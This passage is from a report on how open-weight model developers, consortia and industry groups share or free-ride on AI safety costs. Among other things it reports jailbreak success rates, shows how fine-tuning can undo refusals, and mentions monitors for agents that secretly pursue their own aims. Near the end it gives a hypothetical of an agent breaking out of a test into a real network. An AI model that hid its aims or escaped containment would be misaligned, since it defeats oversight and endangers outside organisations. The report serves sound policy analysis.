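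Few firms seem to have adopted MAI-DS-R1, the safer copy of R1. Hugging Face listed 284 downloads in one month and no outside company offering to host it. That count leaves out Azure customers and people who had downloaded the model earlier and kept it. Either way, a safer copy protects only the users of firms that adopt it, and the original R1 is still available to everyone else.

### Other groups did similar work

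At least three research groups gave R1 models more safety training around the same time. Jiang and colleagues made SafeChain, a set of 40,000 safety examples with written-out reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) presents a set of only 1,000 examples and reports training five of DeepSeek's smaller models on it. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes retrained models in several sizes. The last two papers and Microsoft's model appeared in April 2025.

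On a test of harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model had a harmfulness score of 0.00, against 0.19 for the SafeChain model of the same size. It fully refused 79.0% of unsafe prompts taken from real conversations, against 56.6% for SafeChain. It also scored higher on a mathematics competition, 50.6% against 40.5%. But the RealSafe-R1 models refused more safe prompts than the original R1 models did. A downstream firm looking for a safer R1 would therefore have to compare several versions, which is another cost that each firm bears separately.

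This is weaker evidence of duplication than it first appears. The research groups were comparing ways to train reasoning models for safety, and researchers can learn from a second method even if the first one worked. They also built on each other's work. The *STAR-1* experiments used SafeChain's data as a benchmark, both in full and cut down to 1,000 examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the safety training of already released models as a research topic of its own, and cites six works that use examples of reasoning to do it. Some of this research would probably have gone ahead on other models even if DeepSeek had released a safer R1.

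The overlap with Microsoft is closer to the waste in Tsoy's model, because all four efforts produced separate sets of weights for much the same purpose. But most of the academic models were small, while Microsoft's had the full 671 billion parameters, so they were not direct substitutes. Tsoy's firms also pay to protect their own sales, whereas researchers can be rewarded with publications, which gives them a reason to share their results. A model's safety training can therefore depend on whether researchers find it interesting, and a less famous model than R1 might attract none of this work.

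The testing depended on shared work too. Four of the six public safety scores in *DeepSeek-R1* came from HELM, an independent testing platform, so DeepSeek did not itself have to run those tests on R1. One of those tests uses the red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic, a rival developer. DeepSeek and Microsoft both used HarmBench, which neither had built.

### A developer that paid first: Kimi K3.1 Pro

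Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did some of its safety work before release. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as its earlier K3 model with much more training. The model became better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this ability to security material in two stages of the training and removed it from both, while keeping general coding tasks.

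Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test that uses real, recently disclosed flaws. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the released version is still far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

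Moonshot paid for the work on the data and for at least part of a second training run for comparison. It also gave up an ability that some customers would have liked. The bank in the running example might want a model that is good at finding flaws in the bank's own software, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations do this. Losing this ability does not seem to have hurt the model's general coding much. The model scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

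Most of the benefit of removing a model's hacking ability goes to people who don't use the model, because they are the ones an attacker would target. Downstream firms therefore have little reason to pay for the removal. They also couldn't achieve much by doing it later, because if Microsoft removed hacking ability from its own copy of an open-weight model, an attacker would download the original. Only the developer can keep the more dangerous version from circulating.

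The cut's effect also depends on other developers. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash model solves 85.7% of the same tasks. For an attacker who can use either model, Moonshot's decision lowered the best available score from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half of the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up. The rest of the reduction would affect that attacker only if DeepSeek made a similar cut. Maier also considers 81%, the score after Moonshot's cut, high for a model that anyone can download.

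Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It was also under pressure from governments. British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability in July (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the K3.1 Pro announcement. This timing does not prove why Moonshot acted, but a developer that expects scrutiny or regulation has a private reason to pay for safety, even when it earns nothing from the people it protects.

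### When changes to a copy undo the work

Paying for safety training first is less attractive if the result may not last. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training of a public model could compromise its built-in protections. This can happen even when the new task is harmless. Protection tends to last longer when it comes from removing dangerous material from the training data. But Moonshot removed this material in the later stages of training, so evidence about models that never saw it may not fully apply to K3.1 Pro.

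In the five-party example, the training job costs 100 and is worth 40 to each party. Suppose three of the parties plan to adapt the model and expect to lose three-quarters of that benefit when they do, so the job is worth only 10 to each of them. The job is still worth 110 to the group, but the three adapters will refuse to pay an equal share of 20. The other two won't cover the whole cost, because they gain only 80 between them. The job can go ahead only if the adapters pay no more than 10 each and the other two pay the rest, which is at least 70.

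Firms that adapt the model can avoid the loss by doing the safety training after their other changes or together with them. Microsoft trained for both of its aims and tested the finished model, so it knew what protection its training provided. But each firm has to repeat this work, and may have to do it again with each new version.

Open data makes it cheaper to repeat safety training. If adapting a model weakens that training, the adapter can use the published examples again. The examples can also be useful for later models. Ai2 published Tulu 3 before DeepSeek released R1, and Microsoft could still use Tulu 3's safety questions by having R1 write new answers. A funder who expects users to modify a model heavily may therefore do more lasting good by publishing the examples than by paying for one more safety-trained copy.

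## Models built by consortia: BLOOM, Apertus and the Nemotron Coalition

DeepSeek, Microsoft and Moonshot each decided alone how much to spend on safety. Organisations that build a model together could do better, because they can agree on the safety work and divide its cost before releasing the weights. Three open-weight projects had this chance. In 2022 hundreds of volunteers built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. In 2025 a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus. In March 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies.

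### BLOOM: a licence in place of safety training

When the BLOOM project began, almost every organisation training large language models was a company. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a broader collaboration, BigScience, formed to train one. France's national computing agency, GENCI, awarded a grant of time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer at the public computing centre IDRIS. The company Hugging Face and language researchers in France then started BigScience to use that time. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to its releases.

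The volunteers assembled the training text from 498 datasets, covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. They worked in 30 groups, whose chairs organised themselves. Volunteers chose which groups to join and how much work to do. Le Scao and colleagues mention no minimum contribution and give no figure for spending on safety.

BigScience's members wrote an ethical charter, researched regulation outside the United States, and credited dozens of people for work on the model's broader impacts. But they did not train BLOOM to refuse harmful requests. Methods for teaching refusal were still new in 2022. They also trained a version of the model further on many kinds of written instruction, which improved its performance on ordinary language tasks.

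BigScience relied instead on its Responsible AI License. Anyone can download BLOOM for free but must accept a list of forbidden uses. For example, users may not use the model to harass people or give medical advice, or publish its text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version must impose the same limits on the next user.

In the running example, this licence would stop the hospital from offering patients a medical chatbot. The school could run its homework tutor as long as it told students that a machine was answering. Neither would get a safer model, because a licence does not change what the model writes. The tutor would be no more likely to refuse if a student asked how to make a weapon. A fraudster who never expects to face a court could ignore the licence.

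The licence does have one advantage over safety training. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even by accident, but the same legal terms still apply to every adapted version. For a bank with lawyers and a reputation to protect, those terms may matter more than refusals that its own engineers could undo.

Enforcement also has a free-rider problem. Someone has to discover a forbidden use, which is hard when the offender runs the model on private machines, and then pay for a lawsuit, but most of the benefit goes to the victims and to other users of the model. A volunteer project whose members have returned to their jobs is badly placed to do this for years. BigScience therefore replaced a one-time cost before release with an ongoing cost that somebody would have to pay afterwards.

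Restrictions such as a ban on medical advice also conflict with the usual definition of open-source software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten conditions of that definition, one of which rules out discrimination against any field of use.

### Apertus: safety training, with jailbreaks left to deployers

Apertus comes from EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All 17 members of the core team worked at EPFL, ETH Zurich or both. Engineers at CSCS and people from several other Swiss universities also contributed.

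CSCS provided the computing through a grant on its Alps supercomputer. The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). That excludes the later safety training, for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no separate figure. Separating out the safety training would be difficult because they taught safety in the same stage as helpfulness, reasoning and following instructions.

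Before training, the team filtered toxic text and personal information out of the data because it didn't want to depend only on safety training that users could later undo. These filters reduce abuse and protect privacy, but they do not target material on hacking or weapons, such as the security material that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

After teaching Apertus to follow instructions, the team trained it to prefer some answers over others. Most of the prompts came from a collection that Ai2 had published for its own OLMo 2 models. A Qwen model separated prompts with an agreed answer from those on which people's values differ. Including some prompts from other public datasets, the team had about 381,000 of the first kind and 73,000 of the second. Five Llama and Qwen models and an early version of Apertus wrote answers to them.

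A published scoring model from the company Skywork rated the answers to the uncontroversial prompts. A Qwen model rated each answer to the other prompts from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, which the team had written for this purpose. Its 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus, and one of them covers preventing harm and refusing harmful requests.

The training method, called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, turns each score into a rank. For every prompt *x*, the early version of Apertus writes ten reference answers. The reward *R* for an answer *y* is the fraction of those ten that score no higher than *y*. An answer that matches or beats nine of them gets a reward of 0.9. In its basic form, the method then moves the model towards

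π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*/β) / *Z*

where π₀ is the probability that the early version would write the answer, and π is the new probability. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The team can write and score all the answers before training begins, so this takes much less computing than methods that keep generating new ones.

It also takes little human labour. Volunteers at the two universities labelled 800 prompts to check how well models could sort them. The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether AI chatbots should follow the charter's principles. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed.

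The consortium got most of the other ingredients free from outsiders: prompts from Ai2, answers from Meta and Alibaba models, and scores from Skywork and Alibaba models. Apertus benefited from their work as Microsoft had benefited from Ai2's safety examples. In return, the Swiss team published its own post-training data and code along with the weights, so that others can build on them.

#### What the tests found

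The team ran HarmBench, the same collection of harmful requests that DeepSeek and Microsoft had used, first as written and then with human-devised jailbreak wordings.

| Model | Direct requests that succeeded | Jailbreak attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1% | 10.1% |
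| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.1% | 53.5% |

The larger Apertus model did better on direct requests than all the company models in the table, but jailbreaks more than tripled its failure rate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had chosen not to train for resistance to jailbreaks because users can remove such protection from an open-weight model, and because too much emphasis on safety makes a model less useful. They left this protection to the filters that deployers add.

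The first reason holds for the hospital or a fraudster, since either can retrain a downloaded copy. It is weaker for the school. Students using a hosted homework tutor can type whatever they like, but they cannot change its weights, so resistance built into the model would help. It would also help every other deployer that doesn't change the weights. Without it, each of them has to buy or build a filter, which is the duplicated spending in Tsoy's model.

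The second reason is a real concern, but the comparison suggests there was room to do more. Jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen2.5, a widely used model, only 10.1% of the time. EuroLLM, another publicly funded European model, did slightly better, so a lack of commercial backing does not explain the gap. But HarmBench doesn't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses, and some of the safer models may refuse more of them.

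Language coverage was another problem. The team trained Apertus to converse in 149 languages, but the multilingual safety test it used, LinguaSafe, covers only 12, none of them a national language of Switzerland. Across those 12, the larger model's results were fairly even. Its harm score for questions about crime, where lower is better, ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with 39.1 in English. A public test costs its users almost nothing to adopt, but it covers only the languages its makers chose. The team also tested high-risk cases by hand, including medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing it thought should delay the release.

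#### What deployers have to do

According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, Apertus "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". A bank, a school and a hospital deploying Apertus would each have to adapt the model to its own purpose, test the result and add protection against jailbreaks.

The team made some of this easier by publishing training recipes, evaluation tools and recommended standing instructions for chatbots, which include a summary of the charter. It also set up a public place to report serious failures. If the hospital reports a dangerous answer there, the school can test for the same fault. But reporting takes time and may embarrass the hospital, and the school can read the reports without ever filing one.

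Some deployers will struggle to follow the Apertus team's advice without help. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers in 2026, 18% named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge with open models, and 18% named adapting them.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit contributors by area of work, such as training data or evaluation, but don't describe a rule for how much each institution had to give. Such a rule was less necessary because public money, through CSCS's grant and the universities' staff, had covered the main costs before anyone could refuse to pay.

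### The Nemotron Coalition: optional contributions

NVIDIA (2026) announced its coalition, which aims to build open models that rival the best available, on 16 March. Mistral AI and NVIDIA would develop the first model together, training it on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud computing service, and the other members would help with its later training. The model would be the basis for Nemotron 4, NVIDIA's next family of open models.

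| Founding member | What it was expected to bring |
|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video abilities |
| Cursor | Performance requirements and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Tools for AI agents, tests of their capabilities, and ways to observe their behaviour |
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the first model |
| Perplexity | Expertise in developing models |
| Reflection AI | Work on dependable open systems |
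| Sarvam | Voice features and support for more languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Collaboration on data |

Nobody on this list promised safety training or red-teaming data. LangChain's offer comes closest, because observing an agent can reveal harmful behaviour as well as ordinary mistakes. Reflection's chief executive said the company was joining to build "frontier open and safe models", but he did not say what Reflection would do to make them safe.

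The announcement also doesn't specify how much each member will contribute. NVIDIA wrote that members "may contribute" data, evaluation frameworks, research and experts. It named no minimum, deadline or penalty, and warned that its statements were not a commitment or legal obligation. It gave no budget for safety or any other part of the project.

More members had joined by June, when Prime Intellect (2026), a company that provides tools for training models, listed itself, Naver, H Company and Nous Research alongside the eight founders. It offered more than 2,500 training environments, simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. Most of the subjects it listed, such as software engineering and mathematics, concern ability. One, "calibrated abstention", is closer to safety because it teaches a model not to answer when it does not know. Prime Intellect published licences that let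 anyone reuse its materials, but it did not publish terms of membership.

NVIDIA has kept releasing models in the meantime. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented two from the Nemotron 3.5 family. NVIDIA released another, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, under OpenMDW 1.1, a published licence for AI models. The licence sets out what users may do with the model and does not affect what Coalition members owe one another.

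On 1 December NVIDIA said that the first Nemotron 4 model, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. It credited the Coalition with contributing data and expertise, and said that cybersecurity partners had joined. It is unclear from the announcement's summary whether these partners helped find the model's weaknesses or helped make it better at security tasks.

#### Safety work alongside the Coalition

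The same announcement introduced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing a model's risks. *助力AI管控* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says the tools build on research by NVIDIA and Microsoft. Cisco contributed models and tools for tasks such as checking code and protecting personal information. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent.

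None of these three partners was among the Coalition's founders or the members Prime Intellect named in June. IT之家 describes their work as contributions to Model Risk Bench and does not mention the Coalition. The clearest safety contributions related to Nemotron therefore came through a separate project, to which each partner contributed work close to its own business.

Model Risk Bench also leaves much of the safety work to the firms that use it. A firm chooses a model, measures its risks, trains it further to reduce them and measures again. This matches NVIDIA's advice on its website that open models can be safe when teams evaluate the whole system, apply controls and keep checking how it behaves. The bank would get better tools but would still have to pay for the staff and computing.

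NVIDIA has taken on some responsibility of its own. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which it wrote before the Coalition existed, says that NVIDIA was not then building frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It adds that the company's existing risk framework could identify new dangers in its advanced models and put protections in place. The Coalition now intends to build frontier models, but the March announcement does not say whether the framework will apply to them or which member would do the work.

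### Olson's large member

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why one member of a group may pay for something that everyone uses. Suppose the shared good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that value. This member gains by paying the entire bill if *FV* is greater than *C*. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

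In the five-party example, each party gains 40 from safety training that costs 100, so none of them will pay for it alone. Suppose a chip maker that would gain 150 from the training joins them. It will pay the full 100 because it still comes out 50 ahead, and the other five will contribute nothing.

Even then, the group usually gets less safety work than it should, because the large member stops too early, as in Varian's total-effort case. With the safety formula used there, a chip maker that values a safe model at 16 buys 3 units of work, which makes the model safe with probability 0.75. Five other parties that each value safety at 4 add nothing, though the best amount for all six would be 5 units, which gives a probability of 0.83. Olson expected the largest member to carry more than its share of the burden for the same reason, and called this the small exploiting the great.

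NVIDIA looks like such a member because it sells the hardware that many AI models run on. A free model that attracts new users can increase NVIDIA's hardware sales even if the model itself earns nothing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026), a financial commentary, describes a free NVIDIA dataset as a loss leader for the company's hardware. In ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks*, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester expects AI agents to create lasting demand for computing.

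NVIDIA can also gain from models it had no part in building. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has praised Moonshot's Kimi K3 and said that competition from such models is good for the industry, ITPro reports. Mistral or Reflection would have more reason than NVIDIA to worry about a strong free rival.

This is evidence that NVIDIA has a motive to pay for most of the Coalition's work. Whether it does is unclear, because the company has not published the cost or the members' shares, and the March announcement does not say whether Mistral pays for its use of DGX Cloud. Olson's condition probably holds for computing, where NVIDIA is the natural supplier and the member with the most to gain.

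A consortium member such as NVIDIA may have a much smaller stake in a model's safety than in the model itself. Suppose a model brings a chip maker 1,000 in hardware profits, and a safety-training job costs 100. If skipping the job would put off 3% of users, the job is worth only 30 to the chip maker, which will not pay for it. If skipping it would put off 15%, the job is worth 150 and the chip maker will pay.

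Mozilla's survey gives a rough idea of how much customers care. Concerns about security, privacy or compliance were the second most common challenge with open models, named by 26% of developers. But developers who had stopped using open models named compliance about as often as those who had stayed, and were more likely to complain about practical difficulties in running the models. If that pattern holds for harmful behaviour, which Mozilla did not ask about separately, NVIDIA would sell more hardware by making models easier to run than by making them safer.

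Model Risk Bench suggests that NVIDIA sees some commercial value in safety. Its tools help companies that hesitate to adopt a model because they cannot judge the risks. IT之家 notes that a company can then deploy the safer model through NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models. Olson's argument gives reason to expect this kind of spending, since NVIDIA recovers part of the cost through sales. It gives less reason to expect work that protects strangers, such as making a model harder to turn into a tool for fake intimate images, because those strangers don't buy NVIDIA's chips and the people who would harm them might.

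In the two public projects, the large member was a state. Olson pointed out that states pay for public goods with taxes because voluntary payments would not be enough. Taxpayers had no choice about contributing to the French and Swiss grants, and people in other countries could use the models for free. BLOOM had no refusal training, and Apertus left jailbreaks to its deployers, although public projects might have been expected to do more of the safety work that no customer would pay for. A state has a wider interest in safety than a chip maker because it has to care about citizens who never use the model. But both grants bought computing for research, and neither project reports that its funder asked for a particular level of safety.

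The Coalition's smaller members are not entirely free riders either. Prime Intellect gives away its training environments, which can attract customers to the service it sells for adapting Nemotron models. Members with a business like this will contribute whatever helps their sales, even without a rule to encourage it. None of the eight founders has a similar commercial reason to contribute red-teaming data. A rule that gave members credit for this data would need a way to measure the value of each contribution, and the Coalition has not published such a method.

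## Pooled money and shared findings: the Frontier Model Forum and the SAFE guidelines

Companies that build competing models can still share the cost of safety by paying into a common research fund or telling one another about the attacks and dangerous abilities they discover. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of large AI developers, does both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It focuses on severe dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. According to its *Our mission* page, members' fees pay for its work and members' representatives sit on its board.

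### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation) set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for research outside the companies. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund at "$10 million+", while the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* calls it a $12 million initiative. The Forum does not say how much each donor gave, so the companies may have paid for most of the fund or only a small part of it.

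The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. If the fund's total is $12 million, at most $2.8 million was left for later grants and running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow research projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It has managed the fund since the original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

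Much of the money has gone to tests. The non-profit SecureBio used one grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. This is Varian's best-shot case, in which one good test is enough for everyone. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test, including those whose employers gave nothing to the fund.

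Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. According to the annual report, their release is awaiting a review of whether they could help an attacker. Restricting access to safety data can therefore be a precaution against misuse as well as a way to make users pay.

The Frontier Model Forum chose the second group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is building monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. None of the 11 projects is meant to give a particular company's model more safety training, and each developer still pays for that training itself.

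### What membership costs

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. The grant money seems to be separate, because the second round alone was larger than either year's revenue. Microsoft, one of the six members, reported revenue of about $282 billion for its own 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $3 million every six minutes.

This comparison shows that members could easily afford a much larger pool. Any one of them could pay the Forum's whole budget, like the large member in Olson's theory. But it does not show that they spend little on safety, because the Forum's accounts exclude each member's own safety training, testing and filters, which can cost far more than the fees. Total revenue is also a poor guide to what a reasonable AI safety budget would be, since most of Microsoft's revenue comes from products other than AI models. One would need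 to know what members spend in-house to judge how much of their safety work they share.

A company has a stronger private reason to fund safety research in-house than to pay into a shared fund, because in-house research protects its own products and it can choose what to study. But when companies each build their own test for biological risks, they duplicate one another's work.

In 2024, the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required companies to commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. This goes further than the Nemotron Coalition's announcement, which set no minimum contribution. However, the criteria do not give an amount, and the Forum does not publish each member's fee.

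### Sharing findings between rivals

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety findings. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of findings. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's defences, including jailbreaks. The threats category covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to design a weapon.

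Suppose Google's testers find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Google may share it with Microsoft, which may use it to generate training examples that teach its own models to refuse. Google has then paid for red-teaming data that Microsoft uses for free. Microsoft may use what it learns only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a Forum brief, lists nine permitted uses, including testing models and detecting misuse.

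Sharing is voluntary, confidential and open only to members. Lawyers spent part of the preceding year working out its scope and legal protections. Competition law was one concern, since rivals could use the same channel to agree on prices or release dates. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

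To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The company also needs a record of safety work, including published guidelines for evaluating risks and a review process that can delay or stop a release. The bank, the school and the hospital from the running example could not join. They would benefit only by using a model whose developer had fixed a flaw that another member found.

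In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged jailbreak repositories, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. It gave no counts and did not name the contributors, so all six members may share most of what they find, or one or two may supply nearly everything. In its May brief, the Forum said that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gave no example.

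In its February update, the Forum also said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It was still working on this expansion in May. Its *Publications* page, which lists its output up to 31 July 2026, includes no announcement that an outside company had joined the exchange.

### Why a firm might keep its findings to itself

Computer security had this problem long before AI companies did. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect their own data. Firm *i* spends *x*ᵢ on security and passes a fraction θᵢ of what it learns to the other firm, *j*. If an attacker breaks in, firm *i* loses *L*ᵢ. It chooses its spending to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

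*P*(*x*ᵢ, θⱼ*x*ⱼ) · *L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ

Here *P* is the probability of a break-in, which falls as the firm spends more or receives more from its partner. In the simplest version, *P* depends only on the sum *x*ᵢ + θⱼ*x*ⱼ, so a partner's findings are a direct substitute for the firm's own work. Each firm then has a target for this sum and pays for whatever its partner does not supply.

Suppose both firms have a target of 10 and each shares half of its findings. Each needs to spend only 6.67, because half of the other's 6.67 supplies the remaining 3.33. Both firms are as secure as before, at two-thirds of the cost. But if firm A stops sharing, firm B has to spend the full 10. Half of B's 10 still reaches A, so A needs to spend only 5.

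| Who shares half of their findings | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both firms | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| Only B | 5 | 10 | 15 |

A saves 1.67 by withholding its findings, but this costs B 3.33. B now gets nothing in return for sharing and would lose nothing by stopping. If B stops too, both firms are back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing unless something else rewards them for sharing.

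This happens in the model even though neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a break-in. Real rivals often do, which gives them another reason to stay silent. A firm may also fear that news of an attack will hurt its sales or share price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. Gordon and colleagues had little evidence on actual sharing, but it was discouraging. In a 2002 InformationWeek survey, fewer than 10% of respondents said they told an industry information-sharing centre about security incidents, and about 48% said they told no one.

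A rule that forced the firms to share would lower their costs, but they would still spend too little. Suppose a break-in costs a firm 121 and has probability 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is the firm's own spending plus what it receives from the other. These numbers give the target of 10 used above. If the firms shared half their findings, each would spend only 6.67 because it ignores the benefit to the other. Together they would do best by spending about 8.3 each, which would reduce the probability of a break-in from 9.1% to 7.4%.

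Under other assumptions, sharing can even make firms slightly less secure, because they cut their own security spending by more than their partner's findings make up for. The firms still come out ahead, since they save more on security than they lose to extra break-ins. This result is more worrying for AI models, because a developer may bear little of the loss if its model helps someone attack a hospital that isn't its customer. Sharing could then save developers money while leaving outsiders worse protected.

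Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses expected if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm would then treat the other's losses as its own, and the charges would average zero if both shared and spent as they should. This resembles Varian's fine, except that the sharing organisation would collect it instead of a court. The organisation would have to measure each member's losses, which would be difficult when a jailbreak harms a third party. Gordon and colleagues also mention payments for sharing, subsidised insurance and regulation as alternatives, and warn that badly designed rewards could encourage break-ins.

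### How limiting access can help

The Forum has announced no such charge or payment, but its restriction to members may reduce the incentive to withhold. In the model, firms choose only once how much to share, whereas the Forum's six members deal with one another repeatedly. If one takes jailbreaks and never offers any, the others can notice and withhold theirs. With hundreds of participants, a free-rider would be easier to miss, and if members published everything, they couldn't exclude free-riders.

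Limited access also makes sharing less risky for firms. According to the brief, firms will stop exchanging information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The rules on permitted use make it harder for a rival to profit from a finding in other ways. Confidentiality matters for safety too, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers until every developer had fixed them.

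These protections also keep findings from developers outside the Forum. Once a member has found a jailbreak, sharing it with one more developer takes almost no effort and could make another model safer. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not members, and an attacker who fails against a member's model can try one of theirs. The Forum also hasn't published a penalty for members that share nothing, so reciprocity depends on whether members keep track of one another's contributions.

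The members' reported exchanges count against the model's prediction of no sharing, though without numbers it is hard to say how strongly. Companies also have more reason to share some findings than others. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on the outputs of American ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Meserole told Congress that such copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so there is a safety reason to stop it, but stopping it also protects each company's business from a common rival. A company has less to gain from telling the others about an embarrassing failure of its own model.

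### The SAFE guidelines

In July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a much larger group that develops open security tools for AI. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists Microsoft, Cisco and several members of the Nemotron Coalition, such as LangChain and Reflection AI, among the founding partners. By early August the Alliance had more than 120 members.

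The companies behind the SAFE guidelines contribute mainly code and tools. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists, for example, a Microsoft program that automates red-teaming, a Mistral model that screens content for safety and an NVIDIA scanner that tests models for jailbreaks. It does not mention a common fund. As in the Nemotron Coalition, companies mostly give away work close to their own business. Okta, for example, sells software for managing logins and is working on ways to control what an AI agent may access.

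On 4 August, members of the Alliance published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI. The exchange would notify anyone affected, look for recurring causes and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme through which the aviation industry learns from its mistakes.

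| | Forum's agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Six large developers | Developers, hosts, business customers, researchers, governments and others |
| What they share | Model flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Security incidents and near misses |
| Is sharing required? | No | Yes, for certain incidents |
| Who can use the results | Members, for safety and security only | Anyone, once the advice is public |

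The bank and the hospital could join SAFE, or use its published advice without joining. That advice could include ready-made tests and rules for detecting attacks. For example, if an AI agent broke out of a test and entered a real company's network, the exchange might recommend blocking all network connections except those on an approved list (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*).

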